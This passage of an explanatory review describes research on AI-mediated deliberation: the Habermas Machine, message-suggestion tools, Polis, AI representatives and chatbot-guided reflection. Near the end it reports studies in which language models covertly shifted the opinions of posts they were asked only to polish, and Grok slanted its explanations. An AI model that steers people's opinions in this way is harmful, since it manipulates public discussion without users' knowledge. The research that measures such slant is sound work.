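Flying hundreds of people to Dallas is expensive, which is one reason researchers want AI to do some of the moderator's work. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five deliberated on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Group members never talked to one another directly, and each question took about 15 minutes.

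1. Each member spends five minutes privately writing a short paragraph that gives an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes, and shows the members the statements that do best.
4. The members rank these statements themselves, and each privately writes a criticism of the winner.
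5. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the members rank those too. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The simulated election in step 3 did the most to produce statements that people endorsed, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). The system uses a ranked-choice method that elects any statement that would beat every other one head to head. That rule doesn't guarantee a compromise. Suppose three members of a group rank the statements A, B, C and the other two rank them C, B, A. Statement A beats both others by three votes to two, so it wins, even though two people rank it last and nobody ranks B last. A rule based only on how the least satisfied member ranks each statement would choose B.

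The criticism step gave minority opinions more weight in the group statements. Tessler and his coauthors used a language tool to place each opinion and statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Members preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time.

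In 75 groups, the researchers also appointed one person as mediator, who had some training and could earn a generous bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%, a modest advantage over amateurs. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

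### Whether beliefs moved or only the wording

Tessler and colleagues separately asked members for their own position on each question before and after the session, to see whether beliefs had moved as well. Their index of group agreement was the difference between the percentage of members on one side and the percentage on the other. A group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The index rose by about eight points on average. In the first of three large samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

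So some people changed their position, not just their vote on a text. But the index records only which side people are on, so it can rise even when nobody has moved closer to anyone else. Suppose five members answer 5, 5, 5, 3 and 3 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). If they all move up two points, to 7, 7, 7, 5 and 5, the index jumps from 20 to 100 while the spread stays at 0.98. Some of the change was probably like this, since Tessler and his coauthors found that members tended to shift toward the majority's side, which they describe as parallel updating. They also found signs of real convergence. The more someone endorsed the final statement, the more that person's later position reflected the others' initial views.

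The members' own accounts suggest that much of the group statement's appeal came from its wording. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and had not changed in 60.3%. Yet in 66.6% of rounds, they said the group's final statement expressed their current view better than their original paragraph did. The last two figures add up to more than 100%, so in at least a quarter of rounds, members preferred the group's statement while reporting no change of view. Perhaps the machine's statement expressed their opinion better than they had, or perhaps it was vague enough to suit several opinions.

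Another 372 people took part in a version without a mediator, in which they read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Their agreement index didn't change. This suggests that reading other people's views was not enough to bring members onto the same side, but the researchers recruited these people separately, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized one. The convergence seen with a mediator may not depend on AI, because members' views converged by a similar amount in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

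The last test was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who resembled the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. They met for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. The index of agreement rose again. This time the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction, and found some evidence that they did on five questions. Agreement that the country should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit didn't change.

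Participants may have moved in the same direction because the machine steered them. Tessler and his coauthors checked whether groups that received more statements on the "agree" side moved further toward that side, and found no reliable link. But the assembly had no control group, and unlike a real citizens' assembly, it had no experts or fact-finding. The machine can't check facts either, so a group that shares a mistaken belief may end up with a well-written statement that repeats it.

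### Help with writing, and who talks to whom

Other tools help people phrase the messages they send each other. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which an AI assistant suggested ways to phrase messages in divisive political chats. When one person had the assistant, their partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents have their say, but neither changed their position on the policy they were discussing.

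Better conversations could still reduce division by keeping people with different views in contact. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) reports a study of this with 711 Americans in 80 online sessions. Over four short rounds, participants discussed a controversial topic in chat rooms of three or four people. After each round, they could stay, move to another room or open a new one. In some sessions, GPT-4o suggested messages based only on the user's stance, with instructions to reinforce that stance even if it was divisive. In others, its suggestions also took account of the other members' stances and were meant to acknowledge their points and find common ground.

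The researchers measured segregation by the correlation between the opinions of people who shared a room. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone was with people who agreed with them. The correlation fell by 0.135 over the session when the suggestions included other people's views, a significant drop compared with sessions without AI. It didn't change significantly when the suggestions were built around the user's own stance, but the rooms' average opinions drifted apart faster than they did without AI.

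Only 6.4% of people ever changed their stance, so the rooms became more mixed because different people stayed in them. The tone of the messages seems to explain this, since rooms where people exchanged many friendly messages tended to become more diverse in the next round. In a supplementary experiment, Huq and colleagues showed people only the advice to acknowledge others' points and find common ground, and it had no detectable effect on segregation. People may find that advice hard to follow in the middle of an argument. When the AI applied it for them, they sent 96.3% of the suggestions they used word for word.

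This is good evidence that AI can keep people who disagree in a discussion for about a quarter of an hour. It doesn't show whether they would learn anything from each other if they stayed longer. A January 2026 study of online political discussion, *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, suggests that discussion can become more polite without people agreeing more. After the release of ChatGPT, commenters became less hostile, even in comments that seemed to be written without AI. But replies also lined up more closely with the politics of whatever they were answering, which made the content of the discussion more polarized.

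### Summaries, maps and representatives

As a discussion grows, people stop reading all of it, and an AI summary can cover the parts they skip. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, tested summaries in two experiments on simulated social media. People who saw the summaries wrote better comments but participated less, and their comments became closer in meaning to the summary. People who respond to the same summary share some evidence, but an argument the summary leaves out may drop out of the discussion.

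Polis, a platform for large public consultations, shows people a map instead. Participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. Software then groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which win support in all of them. In a dispute over a new road, the map might show two camps that disagree about the route but both want a lower speed limit. Polis doesn't require anyone to change their mind, and it doesn't hide the disagreement behind a single text. But votes on short statements reveal little about people's reasons, as Tessler and his coauthors point out in their 2026 paper. Researchers have proposed adding language models to summarize those reasons, but *Agora* (2026), a paper on teaching people to find consensus, notes concerns that this would introduce bias, misrepresent participants and give whoever runs the model too much power over what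 the public seems to have said.

All of these tools require people to take part in the discussion themselves. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI representative takes each person's place. The representative interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It then joins discussions on its own, writes an opinion for the user, and ranks possible group statements. Users can correct anything it has written, and a weekly email points them to the contribution that seems most likely to misrepresent them.

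The AI representatives sounded too much alike. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase, and longer notes about a user didn't make the opinions more distinctive. On a similarity measure where 1 means identical, opinions written from notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after the representative interviewed the user on the specific topic. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions were based on topic interviews, but it suggests that the opinions partly reflected the language model's view instead of the user's. A group of such representatives could reach agreement easily because much of the users' disagreement would be missing from the start. Since the users weren't in the discussion, they would have no new evidence or reason to think differently afterward.

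### Scale and fairness against false consensus

The main argument for AI mediation is scale. Tessler and his coauthors (2026) describe how American patients, doctors and advocates argued out a fairer way to allocate donated kidneys. The result was widely praised, but it took 20 years. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), which argues that AI should support deliberation at scale, notes that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, while public comment periods let everyone speak but produce little exchange. Software can summarize thousands of contributions at little extra cost per person. It may also give people a more equal voice. Town halls favor people with free time and confidence, whereas the Habermas Machine gives each member one paragraph and one vote.

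Critics doubt that agreement is the right target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas never thought discussion should be steered toward consensus. On this view, high ratings for a statement don't show that people deliberated well. Participants also need to be able to trace how the system used their contributions, and to challenge it. Tessler and his coauthors partly accept this. They say that people may endorse a statement because it describes a disagreement fairly, without agreeing with everything in it. That is a reasonable aim for a mediator, but it means a high endorsement score doesn't show whether the group agreed.

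*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that language models lack the variety of perspectives that makes deliberation worthwhile, and don't acquire it when told to play different roles. This is a serious problem for AI representatives, but less so for a mediator that starts from what people wrote. Even then, Enríquez and colleagues warn that language models' summaries often underrepresent minority views. The Habermas Machine overrepresented them after its criticism step, which suggests that the problem depends on how a system is designed.

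A mediator may also have its own slant. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve people's social media posts while keeping their voice and meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, for example in favor of gun control and against atheism. Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way. The researchers measured these shifts with software that scores the stance of a text, so it isn't clear how many readers would notice them.

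Small shifts can add up when people respond to each other's edited posts. In the paper's mathematical model, each person's opinion is a number from 0 to 1. At every step, it becomes a weighted average of the opinion they started with and the edited opinions they see:

$$\text{new opinion} = \lambda \times \text{starting opinion} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{average of edited posts}.$$

The AI edits each post by moving it part of the way toward a favored point. Suppose two users start at 0.3 and 0.7, λ is 0.2, and both see the average of their two posts. Without AI, they settle at 0.46 and 0.54. If the AI moves every post a tenth of the way toward 0.8, the first round of edits raises the average post by only 0.03, but the users eventually settle at 0.55 and 0.63, an average rise of almost 0.09. The gap between them is 0.08 either way, so measuring only how far the AI reduced disagreement would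 not reveal this shift.

Companies can introduce such a slant by accident or on purpose. Tsirtsis and colleagues used posts about abortion to test the feature on X that asks Grok to explain a post. Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice posts, and the researchers traced the difference to a single guideline in X's instructions.

### Bringing out the assumptions behind a dispute

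A mediator that looks for wording everyone can accept has little need to find out why they disagree. If two members differ over the death penalty because they disagree about why states adopt it, both will accept a statement that policy should follow the evidence, but it won't resolve their disagreement. Making their background assumptions explicit could be more useful, because settling such a question removed the divergence in Jern and colleagues' model.

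*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In the study, 1,173 Americans met in groups of three to discuss one of three policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them to separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and to imagine how an opponent might reason. The chatbot was told not to argue for either side. Others answered similar questions in writing, without AI, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

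| Preparation | Average change in stance, start to finish | Narrowing of the range of opinion during discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Writing alone | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Unrelated video | 0.79 | 0.37 |

*(Both columns are in points on a 7-point scale. The range is the distance between the two most extreme members of a group.)*

The discussions that followed the chatbot scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a measure of giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for agreement. The improvement was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed. The same AI model that ran the chatbot also scored the discussions, although the researchers checked a sample of its scores by hand and against another model.

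The range of opinion narrowed in every condition, and most in the chatbot groups, though the differences between conditions were small. Before the discussion began, people who wrote alone had become slightly more extreme than the control group, which fits the idea that people thinking alone can end up rehearsing their own side. People who used the chatbot didn't change their minds more overall, but they did more of their rethinking before the discussion and less during it.

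Li and colleagues asked people to notice their assumptions, but the chatbot didn't compare one member's assumptions with another's or try to settle any of them. It couldn't search the web, and it told people who asked for facts to look them up. So the experiment shows that this kind of preparation improves a discussion, but not that a particular assumption was keeping people apart.

A tool that did more would first have to find the right assumption, and a study of AI forecasts suggests that it shouldn't guess. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly forecast the same events, including 59 basketball games. They looked for "cruxes", questions on which the forecasts disagreed and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. When asked to name the cruxes in advance, the models did worse than a random shuffle. For one game between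 Iowa State and Kentucky, a model predicted that free throws would be a crux, but the forecasts differed over facts such as how often Iowa State had forced its opponents to lose the ball in an earlier game. Comparing finished forecasts in pairs worked much better for finding the disagreements.

A mediator could do the same with people by comparing group members' private paragraphs to find where each pair's factual assumptions differed. The Habermas Machine already collects such paragraphs but uses them to write a common statement. Researchers could then test whether an assumption mattered by giving half of the groups reliable information about it before everyone saw the same evidence.
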